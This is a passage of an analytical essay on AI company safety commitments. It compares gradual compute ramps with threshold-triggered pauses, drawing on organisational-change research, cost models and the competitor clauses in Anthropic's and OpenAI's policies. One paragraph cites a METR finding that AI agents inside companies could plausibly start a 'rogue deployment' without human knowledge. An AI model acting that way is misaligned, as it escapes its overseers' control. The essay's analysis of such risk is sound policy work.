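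Both numbers rest on comparisons with nuclear power. Safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, by ptd's reading of the sources. The worst nuclear disaster did about $700 billion of damage, while ptd puts the most damaging AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion, a gap of roughly seven or eight doublings. If danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes, damage on that scale becomes possible at a score between about 203 and 208. ptd admits that this calculation is heavily simplified. The comparison is also a weak basis for the 25 percent, because nuclear builders spend the money on protections that engineers already understand, while much of AI safety is still research. It still produces a definite number that a company could accept or reject, and ptd mainly hopes to set a precedent for stricter measures later.

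Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. Tying many small steps to a score could also weaken that incentive, because a company has less to gain from disputing a higher score if it only has to devote a few more percentage points of its compute to safety.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a shift triggered by thresholds rather than a gradual one. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Policy would encourage a company to move resources to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, only if the company exceeded a threshold. Such a conditional promise would still appeal to people who doubt that automation will become dangerous, but it leaves the whole shift until the moment that worries Cotra.

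The shift could be large. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to serving customers. If total compute grew by 25 percent a quarter, a company would need about six quarters to make that change without reducing the absolute amount of compute for capability research.

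Dean and Larsen mainly address how to verify such a change. Companies would log every computing job and its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), then publish totals by type of work. They argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be slightly larger than one of the 5.625-point steps in the invented example. An auditor could then confirm a year's change much more reliably than a single quarter's.

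### Slowing development in steps

A gradual increase in safety effort that never reduces compute for capabilities is easy to adopt, partly because it does little to slow AI development. People who think AI is advancing too fast want it to slow down, and some of them argue that the slowdown should be gradual too.

If AI seemed about to go from automating research to vastly exceeding human ability in a year, Cotra would want the world to take ten or twenty years over that transition instead. She hopes for a pause at that point, but not one where everyone stops for ten years and then starts again. She thinks "slowly inching our way up" is better than pausing, unpausing and then having a jump.

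Part of Cotra's reasoning is that a pause need not be all or nothing. The share of AI labour that goes into improving AI could be anywhere from nearly all to none, and she imagines a series of small pauses and small shifts of labour. It might be worth improving AI a little further if that made it much better at, say, defending against biological weapons while leaving it controllable. Society would then spend longer with systems that are useful but not yet too powerful, whereas a long pause with weaker AI would give up that help.

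A critic made a parallel argument about regulation in the forum debate over Karnofsky's post on version 3 of Anthropic's policy. The critic argued that conditional commitments change nothing until some future trigger, and that nobody had worked out how to connect a test of a model's abilities to government action. Regulators should instead aim to slow AI progress right away, ideally in increments, until it has effectively paused. The critic suggested taxing AI chips, restricting data centre construction and making developers liable for the harm their systems cause. Liability would act as an immediate tax on development, with a heavier burden on more capable systems, so it would tighten as AI improved without anyone having to announce a new step.

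A defender of conditional commitments replied that there had been almost no political support for deliberately slowing AI, and that testing models and requiring matching safeguards had achieved more. The defender also thought a global pause in 2023 would have sacrificed valuable research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. Although the critic had not asked for a pause in 2023, this is a reason not to slow down too early by any method, because weak models pose less danger and are less useful for safety research.

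The two approaches are compatible. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) supported company policies based on thresholds as a step toward regulation. It also suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of leading models grows, to give society "a smoother ramp" for adapting to AI and reduce the risk of surprises.

The AI Futures Project gives practical reasons for starting early. A government that plans to act at a milestone may change its mind before then. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Early measures also set a precedent, and institutions learn from them how to run stricter ones later. The group's members agree on starting moderate measures now to gain this experience, but they disagree about whether slowing AI development aggressively today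 would do much good.

The same group sees a serious weakness in slowing AI with fixed shares of compute. Under one rule it considers, companies would give at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Holding those shares constant would gain most of the extra time while AI was still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with solving the problem. This favors limits that tighten as AI improves. But the tightest limits would then apply when competition is fiercest, so a gradual approach cannot entirely avoid the hardest decisions.

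### Starting before anyone knows what will work

The main objection to an early start is that nobody knows which safety research will be useful for much more capable systems. A company could spend years on methods that turn out not to matter. The work might also take much less effort later. Cotra herself expects AI help to be most valuable just before progress becomes extremely fast, because systems that excel at AI research could then help make AI better at other subjects, such as biodefence.

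A ramp limits the waste because the company uses little compute at first. In the invented example, it uses only about 16 percent of its two-year safety compute in the first four quarters, and a third in the last quarter. If everything the company tried in the first year failed, it would still have most of its safety compute left.

Cotra answers that some work takes a long time however capable AI becomes, so people should start now on the work that future AI will speed up least. Her examples include stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, and building public agreement around an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI. Politicians can take years to consider such an idea. This is a good reason to begin certain projects early, but few of them depend on an AI company's inference compute. It is a weaker reason for a company to spend 10 percent of that compute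 on safety this year rather than next.

A more direct reason to raise safety effort gradually is that companies need practice in using AI for safety work. Cotra said that her own foundation should start before full automation, by regularly testing whether AI could do its work and that of the researchers it funds, and by tracking whether its spending on AI labour was rising in line with what AI could do. An AI company has even more to learn, because it must find out how far it can trust AI systems to do safety research. Checking everything slows the work down, but if people check too little, they may hand control to systems that are working against them. METR concluded in 2026 that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A company that had rarely used AI for safety research would have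 to learn how to supervise it during the most hurried months.

Some safety work is useful immediately. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, for example, covers systems that are already running, so its value does not depend on guessing which research will matter in five years. It adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

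Gan tests the objection in an economic model. Among the rules he tried that fix the safety share in advance, committing before the safety technology is known makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception could be important, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. This overlap is also why the group wants to start at 5 percent and publish the results.

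A slow ramp may also start too low, according to Gan's model. When the extra compute comes from customers, the risk in the model is lower if the company does more of the safety work early, relative to when customers use their share. At the baseline budget, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if the danger at full speed is high, and from 25 to 14 percent if it is lower. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. But if he is roughly right, a company that can spare compute from its customers should begin well above 5 percent.

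## Whether large organisations can change course abruptly

A company that began well above 5 percent would have to change suddenly at the outset, and Cotra doubts that large corporations handle sudden change well, citing the foundation where she worked as an example. Sociologists and management researchers have studied organisational change in minicomputer makers, banks, newspapers and start-ups. They give good reasons to expect organisations to resist change, but they also found that companies that changed fundamentally often did so in one burst.

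### Why organisations resist change

Organisational inertia is the tendency of organisations to keep their strategy, budgets and routines when circumstances change. The classic account is *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1984). They studied organisations roughly as ecologists study species. New organisations appear, others fail, and over time the failures determine which kinds remain.

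They argue that customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can explain how they spent their money and reached their decisions. An organisation that can do neither is more likely to fail. Doing both requires stable roles, procedures and lines of authority, which are hard to change. They conclude that selection favours organisations with high inertia, even though nobody set out to create it.

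In Hannan and Freeman's account, an organisation has high inertia if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. A company that needs a year to reorganise has high inertia in an industry that changes every few months, but not in one that changes every decade. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a company could therefore have much higher inertia even if it reorganised as quickly as before.

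They also separated an organisation's core from its periphery. The core consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. The periphery includes the number and size of its departments. Changing the core is riskier because it destroys the reliability that kept the organisation alive. Staff have to learn new roles, old procedures stop working, and customers no longer know what to expect. For a while, the organisation is about as likely to fail as a new one. It may fail before completing the change, even if the new arrangement would have been better.

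Raising safety's share of a company's compute from 5 to 10 percent mostly changes the size of a department. An increase to 50 percent comes much closer to the company's core, because it changes how the company uses half its machines and probably who has authority over training runs. A ramp might therefore let a company change its core through a series of steps that each look peripheral, which would be an advantage if small changes add up.

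Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) later formalised part of the argument in *The evolution of inertia*. They proved that in a closed population of organisations, the median level of inertia rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly when the parts of an organisation are intricately connected and its members cannot easily see how those connections work. Both conditions plausibly hold at AI companies, where research, product and security teams depend on the same chips and models. But these results are deduced from assumptions, and selection works through the failure of organisations. The leading AI companies are young and few of them have failed, so selection has had little chance to make them inert.

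### How companies divide money

Setting a safety share is a budget decision, so research on how companies divide money is relevant. Companies with several businesses tend to take money from divisions that do well and give it to divisions that do badly. Researchers had usually attributed this to a conflict of interest between headquarters and the heads of divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that it reflects a more general tendency to split money evenly, which makes the outcome depend on how the options are grouped. This effect is called partition dependence.

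This bias differs from the tendency to repeat last year's budget, and it could raise or lower safety's share. An even split gives safety 10 percent if it is one of ten budget lines, but 50 percent if managers first divide the money between safety and everything else. Real managers would only move partway toward these figures, and capital for business divisions is different from compute for research teams. Still, a company that wanted to spend more on safety might do well to change its budget categories before debating the amounts.

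Bardolet, Brown and Lovallo (2017), in *The Effects of Relative Size, Profitability, and Growth on Corporate Capital Allocations*, note that companies often compare projects or divisions when they allocate money, instead of judging each one separately. A safety team, which has no sales to report, would then have to compete with product teams in every budget round. If it had a fixed minimum share of the budget, it would not have to compete for that money, whether the company raised the minimum in one step or in eight.

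### Fundamental change in bursts

In the punctuated equilibrium model of organisational change, an organisation makes only small adjustments for years and then changes its strategy, structure and distribution of power all at once. Romanelli and Tushman (1994) tested the model on American minicomputer makers in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*. A large majority of the transformations they identified were rapid and affected most or all areas of the company's activity. Small changes in strategy, structure and power did not accumulate into fundamental ones. Major changes in a company's environment and the arrival of a new chief executive influenced transformations.

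The most serious evidence against ramps is that small changes failed to add up. One possible reply is that those companies were presumably making ordinary adjustments, with no published target to keep them moving in the same direction. Eight increases of 5.625 points add up to 45, but changes in strategy and power don't accumulate that way. A company could reach 50 percent on paper while the same executives made the same decisions about which models to train and when to release them.

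The minicomputer study supports the case for trigger commitments less than it first seems to. It covers how companies transformed themselves when they did, but a trigger commitment requires a company to transform whenever its models reach a threshold. That is harder, and the study provides little evidence about whether a company could do it.

Eleven years later, Wischnevsky and Damanpour's *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (2005) repeated the test in a calmer industry, using the histories of 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995. Sudden transformations were common, but so were other kinds. Gradual change can therefore also transform an organisation, at least in banking. The AI industry probably changes at a pace closer to that of the minicomputer industry, so the earlier result deserves more weight here.

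The banks were more likely to transform themselves suddenly after a major shift in regulation or after appointing a top executive from outside the company. A capability threshold is neither of these, but a law requiring action at the threshold would be similar to a major shift in regulation. Severe declines in performance made a transformation less likely, which gives reason to doubt that a company would reorganise around safety while losing ground to rivals. Sudden transformations had no significant effect on the banks' later performance, so there is little sign that abruptness did lasting damage.

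The order of changes may matter more than their speed. Amis, Slack and Hinings (2004), in *The pace, sequence, and linearity of radical change*, used data gathered in real time over 12 years. They found that rapid change across a whole organisation did not determine whether it completed a radical transformation, but that early change to certain high-impact elements was necessary. At an AI company, one such element might be the power to stop a training run. If so, giving a safety team that power in the first year could do more to help the company change course later than giving the team another five percentage points of the company's compute.

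### Change by the clock and change by events

In a study published in 1994, Connie Gersick examined what triggers change by following one venture-backed start-up, interviewing its leaders and investors every month and observing its board meetings. She found that the company reconsidered its direction on dates it had chosen in advance (time-based pacing) and took actions once the right events had occurred (event-based pacing). The two kinds of pacing led to systematically different patterns of momentum and change.

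A trigger commitment uses event-based pacing, and a ramp by date uses time-based pacing. In the start-up Gersick studied, changes of direction came at set dates, which is slight evidence that time-based pacing suits a change as large as a shift to safety better. But this was one small company, and it used both kinds of pacing. An AI company can also use both, as Anthropic did when its first policy scheduled tests by date and by growth in compute.

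In *The Art of Continuous Change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) provide much richer evidence on the role of the calendar. They argue that the punctuated equilibrium model overlooks companies that change all the time. Hewlett-Packard, for instance, turned from an instruments company into a computer company through a stream of new products, without an abrupt break. Between 1993 and 1995, Brown and Eisenhardt studied business units at nine computer companies and conducted 81 interviews, most about 90 minutes long. Their paper compares three units that were good at developing several products at once with three that were not, leaving out the three in the middle to make the contrast clearer.

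At the successful units, an average of more than 90 percent of projects were on schedule and on time to market. All three moved from one product to the next at predictable intervals, 18 months at one, 24 at another and 12 to 24 at the third. None of the less successful units had regular intervals. Brown and Eisenhardt suggest that a rhythm keeps up a sense of urgency and helps people coordinate their work. It also gives managers a regular occasion to drop a plan that has become obsolete.

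The unit called Midas released a new version of its main product every two years. While the old version went into manufacturing, senior technical experts spent six months designing the next one. The other engineers worked on small projects during that time, then moved to the new product according to their specialities. Midas once departed from this schedule to answer a competitor with an extra product. The extra product tied up staff and delayed the main one, and salespeople could not explain the difference between the two. Sales of the main product suffered, and the managers vowed never to depart from the schedule again.

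Another unit, Wanderer, mostly reacted to events. It started one project in December, stopped it in late March and tried to revive it in mid-May. By then some of the team had moved to other work, and their replacements had a lot to learn. An AI company that pauses training and later resumes it could have the same problem, especially if it has promised the idle researchers to other projects.

This is good evidence for planning changes by date but weak evidence for making them small. Every two years, most of the engineers at Midas moved to the new product together. A company that copied Midas could promise to move half its compute to safety in a single step on a fixed date. Gersick's earlier research similarly found that project groups made a marked transition midway between the start of a project and its deadline, so the timing of the change depended on the schedule, but the change was not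 gradual.

Brown and Eisenhardt also chose their cases by performance, and a well-run unit may simply be better at keeping to a timetable. The managers rated their own projects. An engineer who moves from developing one computer to the next is still working toward the company's old goal of selling computers.

The same study illustrates the risk of basing a schedule on a single forecast. The managers of a unit called Saturn expected customers to move to a new technology sooner than they did, and the unit lost touch with its existing customers for a year. The successful units ran many cheap experiments instead. One of them, Midas, put five to ten developers on an experimental product, compared with 40 on a main one. A safety ramp could start similarly, with small teams trying several methods before the company commits a large share of its machines to any method.

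### When a threat frees money

A trigger commitment relies on everyone at a company taking the danger seriously and acting once the company announces that its model has reached a dangerous level. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers facing digital competition suggests that such alarm would help the company commit resources to the problem but make its routines harder to change.

Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organisation uses it. He studied eight newspapers through interviews, archival documents and direct observation, according to AcaWiki's *Unbundling the structure of inertia*. When managers saw digital media as a threat, they found the money to respond, but their routines became more rigid. Gilbert attributed this partly to a contraction of authority and less experimentation, according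 to Managing Research Library's *organizational inertia*.

Cotra worries that companies will never move AI labour to safety work. Gilbert's study of newspapers suggests a different failure, in which a company moves the compute but uses it badly. A few senior executives might take over decisions at the worst moment, and researchers might run more of the tests they already know when they need new ones. Extra compute would not fix either problem. A company that had spent two years using AI systems for safety research would at least have some suitable routines.

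Gilbert studied eight newspapers and held that seeing a threat was both necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. Eight newspapers is a small sample for such a general claim. The ESCP piece summarises a later study that repeated and extended Gilbert's work because of its limitations.

Managers at an AI company may not feel the kind of threat that led newspapers to loosen their budgets. Digital media threatened the newspapers' own income, whereas a model that can automate AI research threatens the public and is also an enormous commercial opportunity for the company that built it.

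### Crash programmes

Even if a company could move all its resources overnight, it might achieve less with them than if it had moved them gradually. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a company's know-how to water in a bathtub. Research spending flows in through the tap, and know-how leaks away as it becomes obsolete. A company can open the tap at once, but the tub takes time to fill. Similarly, the share of resources spent on safety is a flow that can jump from 5 to 50 percent in a day, but the ability to make a powerful model safe is a stock that takes time to build.

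They add that spending a given amount on research each year produces more know-how than spending twice as much each year for half as long. They call this a time compression diseconomy and compare it to teaching an MBA in one year instead of two. Students would learn less even if every input except time were doubled. Citing research from the 1960s, they write that crash research programmes are typically less effective than those that spread spending over a longer period.

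Suppose, for illustration, that the know-how a company gains in a quarter equals the square root of what it spends. If it spends 10 units a quarter for eight quarters, it gains 8 × √10, or about 25 units. If it spends all 80 units in the last quarter, it gains √80, or about 9. Know-how gained early has more time to become obsolete, which favours spending late, but the company would have to lose about a third of its know-how every quarter before spending everything in the last quarter did as well.

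Losing a third each quarter may not be extreme in AI safety, because a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, and several generations can pass in two years. The square root is also only a guess, and Dierickx and Cool say that many assets do not build up in the way they describe. Their argument concerns things a company cannot buy, such as its own research skill or the trust of its customers. If other laboratories publish good safety methods, a company that starts late can copy them for almost nothing, but it would still need staff who know how to apply them.

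Another of their ideas, asset mass efficiency, more directly supports starting safety work early. A company that already has a large stock of know-how often finds it easier to add more. The idea matters less for how the company increases its effort after it starts.

### The cost of eight steps and of one

Dierickx and Cool connect their point to strictly convex adjustment costs, a standard idea in the economics of investment, in which the cost of a change rises faster than its size. Moving ten researchers to a new field might take one experienced supervisor, while moving a thousand at once might leave nobody free to supervise them.

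The company from the earlier example moves its safety share from 5 to 50 percent, a change of 0.45. Suppose each step costs *c* times the square of its size. A single jump then costs

0.45² × *c* = 0.2025*c*.

Eight equal steps of 0.05625 cost

8 × 0.05625² × *c* = 0.0253*c*,

which is an eighth as much. In general, *n* equal steps cost 1/*n* of the single jump.

Each change may also have a fixed cost, *F*, whatever its size. Managers have to negotiate the new budget, teams have to replan their projects, and some work has to wait while they do. The jump incurs this cost once and the ramp incurs it eight times. The ramp is cheaper only if

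0.0253*c* + 8*F* < 0.2025*c* + *F*,

which means that *F* must be less than about 0.0253*c*.

A company can also choose a number of steps other than one or eight. Under these assumptions, the cheapest number is roughly 0.45 × √(*c*/*F*).

| Fixed cost of each change | One jump | Three steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203*c* | 0.068*c* | 0.025*c* |
| 0.01*c* | 0.213*c* | 0.098*c* | 0.105*c* |
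| 0.0253*c* | 0.228*c* | 0.143*c* | 0.228*c* |
| 0.05*c* | 0.253*c* | 0.218*c* | 0.425*c* |

When one jump and eight steps cost the same, three steps cost about 37 percent less than either. A single jump is cheapest only when the fixed cost is above about 0.1*c*. A few large steps are therefore a fairly safe choice for a company that does not know its own costs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cost rises with the square of the change. If moving 45 points costs only nine times as much as moving five, splitting the change saves nothing, and any fixed cost per move makes a single step cheaper. Reassigning chips may be close to this case, because the thousandth chip is about as easy to reassign as the first. Moving people is different because they need managers, training and sometimes persuasion. The same company might sensibly move its compute in one step and its staff in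 several.

A schedule could also lower the fixed cost, because a company that has already agreed on the size and date of each increase does not have to negotiate every one from scratch. In the successful units that Brown and Eisenhardt studied, moving from one product to the next had become routine. This benefit disappears if executives reopen the agreement each quarter, and they have eight chances to do so under the ramp and one under the jump.

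In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002), Hannan, Polos and Carroll consider how one change in an organisation can set off a cascade of others. Their theory implies that an organisation's risk of failure rises the longer it spends reorganising. This seems to be a reason to complete a change quickly.

The danger of a long reorganisation applies to a ramp only if the steps overlap. Suppose the risk at any moment is proportional to how long the current reorganisation has lasted. One reorganisation lasting eight quarters then carries eight times the total risk of eight separate one-quarter reorganisations. If the company settles down after each step before starting the next, it avoids most of the danger. If the first step is still causing disputes when the second begins, the company may spend two years in continuous upheaval. A quarter is a short time for a large company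 to absorb a change, which is another reason to prefer fewer steps.

### From minicomputers to AI companies

Most of this research describes companies that existed decades before the present AI industry, and AI companies differ from them in ways that make change easier. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and older organisations tend to have more trouble adapting. Rapid growth also lets a company assign new machines and staff to safety without taking them from other work. Google DeepMind has less of this advantage because it is part of a much older and larger corporation.

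Small shifts may be easier than large ones. Constantin reported staff moves at Anthropic in November 2026, which suggest that the company can redirect some people to safety fairly quickly, although an announcement does not show how long the moves took. AI companies have also sometimes halted a release at short notice. Both kinds of action are much smaller than reassigning half the company, but they are some evidence that large AI companies are not limited to gradual change.

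Other differences make change harder for an AI company. The minicomputer makers, banks and newspapers stood to survive or make money if they changed successfully, whereas a company that moves half its compute to safety may lose sales and fall behind its rivals. These studies therefore probably make a sudden shift to safety look easier than it would be. They make a gradual shift look easier too, since no company in them had to keep making costly changes for years for the benefit of outsiders.

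AI labour makes the comparison still less certain. Much of the inertia that Hannan and Freeman described comes from people who have learned particular roles and want to keep them. Copies of an AI model have no department to defend, and a company could switch thousands of them from capability research to safety research by changing their instructions. The people who direct and check them cannot be copied, so as AI takes over more of the work, inertia may come to depend on a small group of executives and reviewers, who could act very quickly or become a severe bottleneck.

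A company shifting resources to safety could plan each part according to how long it takes. Hiring supervisors, learning how far to trust AI systems with safety research, and deciding who may stop a training run are slow, so the company has good reason to start on them early and follow a schedule. It can move compute later, provided that it has practised doing so. For example, it could give half its internal inference compute to safety for one week each year. It would learn how long the move takes, which managers resist it, and whether the safety teams have enough useful work to use the compute.

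## When a company has reason to keep each kind of promise

A company that had practised moving half its compute to safety work, and could do it within a week, might still decide against it when the time came. The decision depends on what the company would lose by keeping its promise and by breaking it. Both losses can change a great deal between when it makes the promise and when it has to act.

### Promises that are easier to make than to keep

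The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but not the best one to carry out later, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their goals. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood protection. If people believe it, they build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better choice, and a government that is free to choose will do so. People can predict this, so they build there despite the announcement.

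A promise to pause has the same weakness. The company gives up almost nothing at first, and the promise may reassure regulators, attract staff who care about safety and encourage rivals to promise the same. By the time the company has to pause, it has already had most of these benefits. It also has a model capable enough to cross a dangerous threshold, which is probably the most valuable it has ever built, and rivals may be only months behind.

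A company can persuade itself not to pause even if it isn't greedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic's example improves safety practices across the industry, and more so when the company is in the lead. Anyone who believes this will see falling behind as a loss for safety as well as for revenue. Anthropic once said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, though Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better.

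A company with a gradual commitment may also prefer, each quarter, to put off the next step. But the first step comes soon, so outsiders find out early whether the company keeps its word. A company with a trigger commitment may go for years without having to do anything expensive, so its good record in those years is weak evidence of what it will do at the threshold.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years, too late to help with whatever was tempting Congress when it passed them. AI companies' policies have no such delay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic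 must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

A six-month delay before any weakening took effect would make either kind of promise more credible, but it would also hold the company to rules it had good reason to correct. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revised a promise because it learned something or because the promise became burdensome.

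### The penalty for a missed step

An invented example shows when dividing a promise into steps makes it easier to keep. Suppose a company has promised to pause training. It would lose 100 units of value by pausing, through lower revenue and a weaker position against rivals. It would lose only 60 by breaking the promise, through damage to its reputation, staff departures and trouble with regulators, so it breaks the promise.

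If the company instead divides the same effort into ten steps that cost 10 each, what it does next depends on the penalty for missing a step.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Penalty for breaking it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pause | 100 | 60 | Breaks it |
| Each of ten steps, low penalty | 10 | 6 | Skips the step |
| Each of ten steps, high penalty | 10 | 15 | Takes the step |

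Each step costs the company a tenth as much as the pause. If the penalty also falls to a tenth, from 60 to 6, the company has as much reason to cheat as before. If it falls only to a quarter, from 60 to 15, the company keeps its promise. A ramp is therefore more credible than a single large commitment only if the penalty for missing a step shrinks proportionally less than the cost of the step.

There are reasons to think a company would keep a gradual commitment. It can plausibly argue that a long pause would ruin it, but it would struggle to say the same about five more percentage points of compute. A date also leaves less to dispute than an ambiguous test of a model's abilities. And a company that kept missing its steps would face some of the penalty continuously, because it would give rivals an advantage in every round of hiring. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned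 down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

A broken promise to pause is easier to notice than small shortfalls in a gradual commitment may be. If a company releases a model it promised to withhold, the breach is obvious. If it gives safety 18 percent of its compute after promising 22, perhaps nobody outside the company will find out. Even the stricter logging that Dean and Larsen describe could miss a gap that small. Outsiders may also get used to missed steps and criticize the fifth much less than the first.

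A company faces the penalty only if somebody notices the breach. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected penalty falls from 15 to 7.5, and the company skips the step. It takes the step only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. A promise to pause training or internal use has some of the same problem, because a company can continue either one out of public view.

Later steps will also probably cost more, because capability research becomes more valuable as AI improves. Suppose the ten steps cost 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which still adds up to 100. If every skipped step is certain to be discovered and brings a penalty of 15, the company takes the first seven steps, is indifferent about the eighth and skips the last two. It has then made between 49 and 64 percent of the effort it promised, whereas the company that broke its pause has made none. This is an advantage of ramps,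 but the skipped steps are the ones due when AI is most capable. To prevent that, the penalties would have to rise with the costs.

### Clauses about competitors

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by including an exception for when keeping it would be most damaging to the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

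This wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet that threshold.

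Anthropic's exception has grown over time. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the company's policy, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Both versions started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken. Since version 3, Anthropic has started from more modest safeguards and promised to go further only under conditions that depend on its competitors.

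An appendix to the July 2026 version sets out these conditions. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The last row of the table gives the situation the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
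| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |
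| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | Nothing specific |

A sympathetic reading is that this is prudent realism. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The remaining commitments are also ones a company might keep. If a clear lead reduced the cost of the pause in the example from 100 to 40, a penalty of 60 would be enough. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that retains a promise it won't honor. They add that the older exception would have given a company using it an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

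On the less generous reading, the exception makes the promise empty. A single careless competitor is enough to create the situation in the last row, which is the one most people worry about. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong or clear, and it admits that it often will not have enough information to tell. If several companies adopt similar exceptions, each can cite the others to justify using its own. Williams and Freund also regret the loss of a signal, because a company that paused would show that it took the danger seriously, and that might push governments to act. Admitting to high risk in a report while defending a release would not have the same effect.

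Anthropic still has some obligations in the uncovered case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing there too. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve its risk report, and the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors'. These rules and OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment make it harder to use the excuse quietly. But neither policy obliges a company to stop in a close race with a careless rival, so the public should not count on a pause in that situation.

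A ramp could include a gentler exception that lets a company put off its next increase if rivals fall behind on their own steps, while keeping the share it has already reached. Some steps may also be cheap enough to need no exception. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed unconditionally to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals.

### Matching promises

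If rivals slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 calling for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that the signatories acknowledge no company can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each does better still by cheating while the others cooperate. A shared promise therefore needs some way to remove the advantage of cheating.

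One way to discourage companies from breaking a pause is for all of them to resume as soon as one does. In the invented example, suppose breaking a one-year pause would be worth 100 to a company if its rivals stayed paused, or about 25 a quarter. If rivals notice and resume within a quarter, the company gains only about 25, which is less than the penalty of 60. If they take three quarters to notice, it gains about 75, which is more than the penalty.

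Matching can support both kinds of commitment, but it suits ramps better. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that two people who have each promised a large donation, on condition that the other gives too, may both be afraid to go first. If they divide it into a series of small donations, each can test the other's good faith while risking little. AI companies could similarly raise their safety shares by a few points at a time and wait for the others to follow, whereas the first company to pause risks far more.

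American antitrust law is an obstacle because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could be one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company can instead announce what it will do if others do the same, as Anthropic does in its appendix, without signing an agreement, although courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave. Rivals who renegotiated a ramp at every step would risk legal trouble more often than rivals who made a single agreement about a threshold.

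### Law

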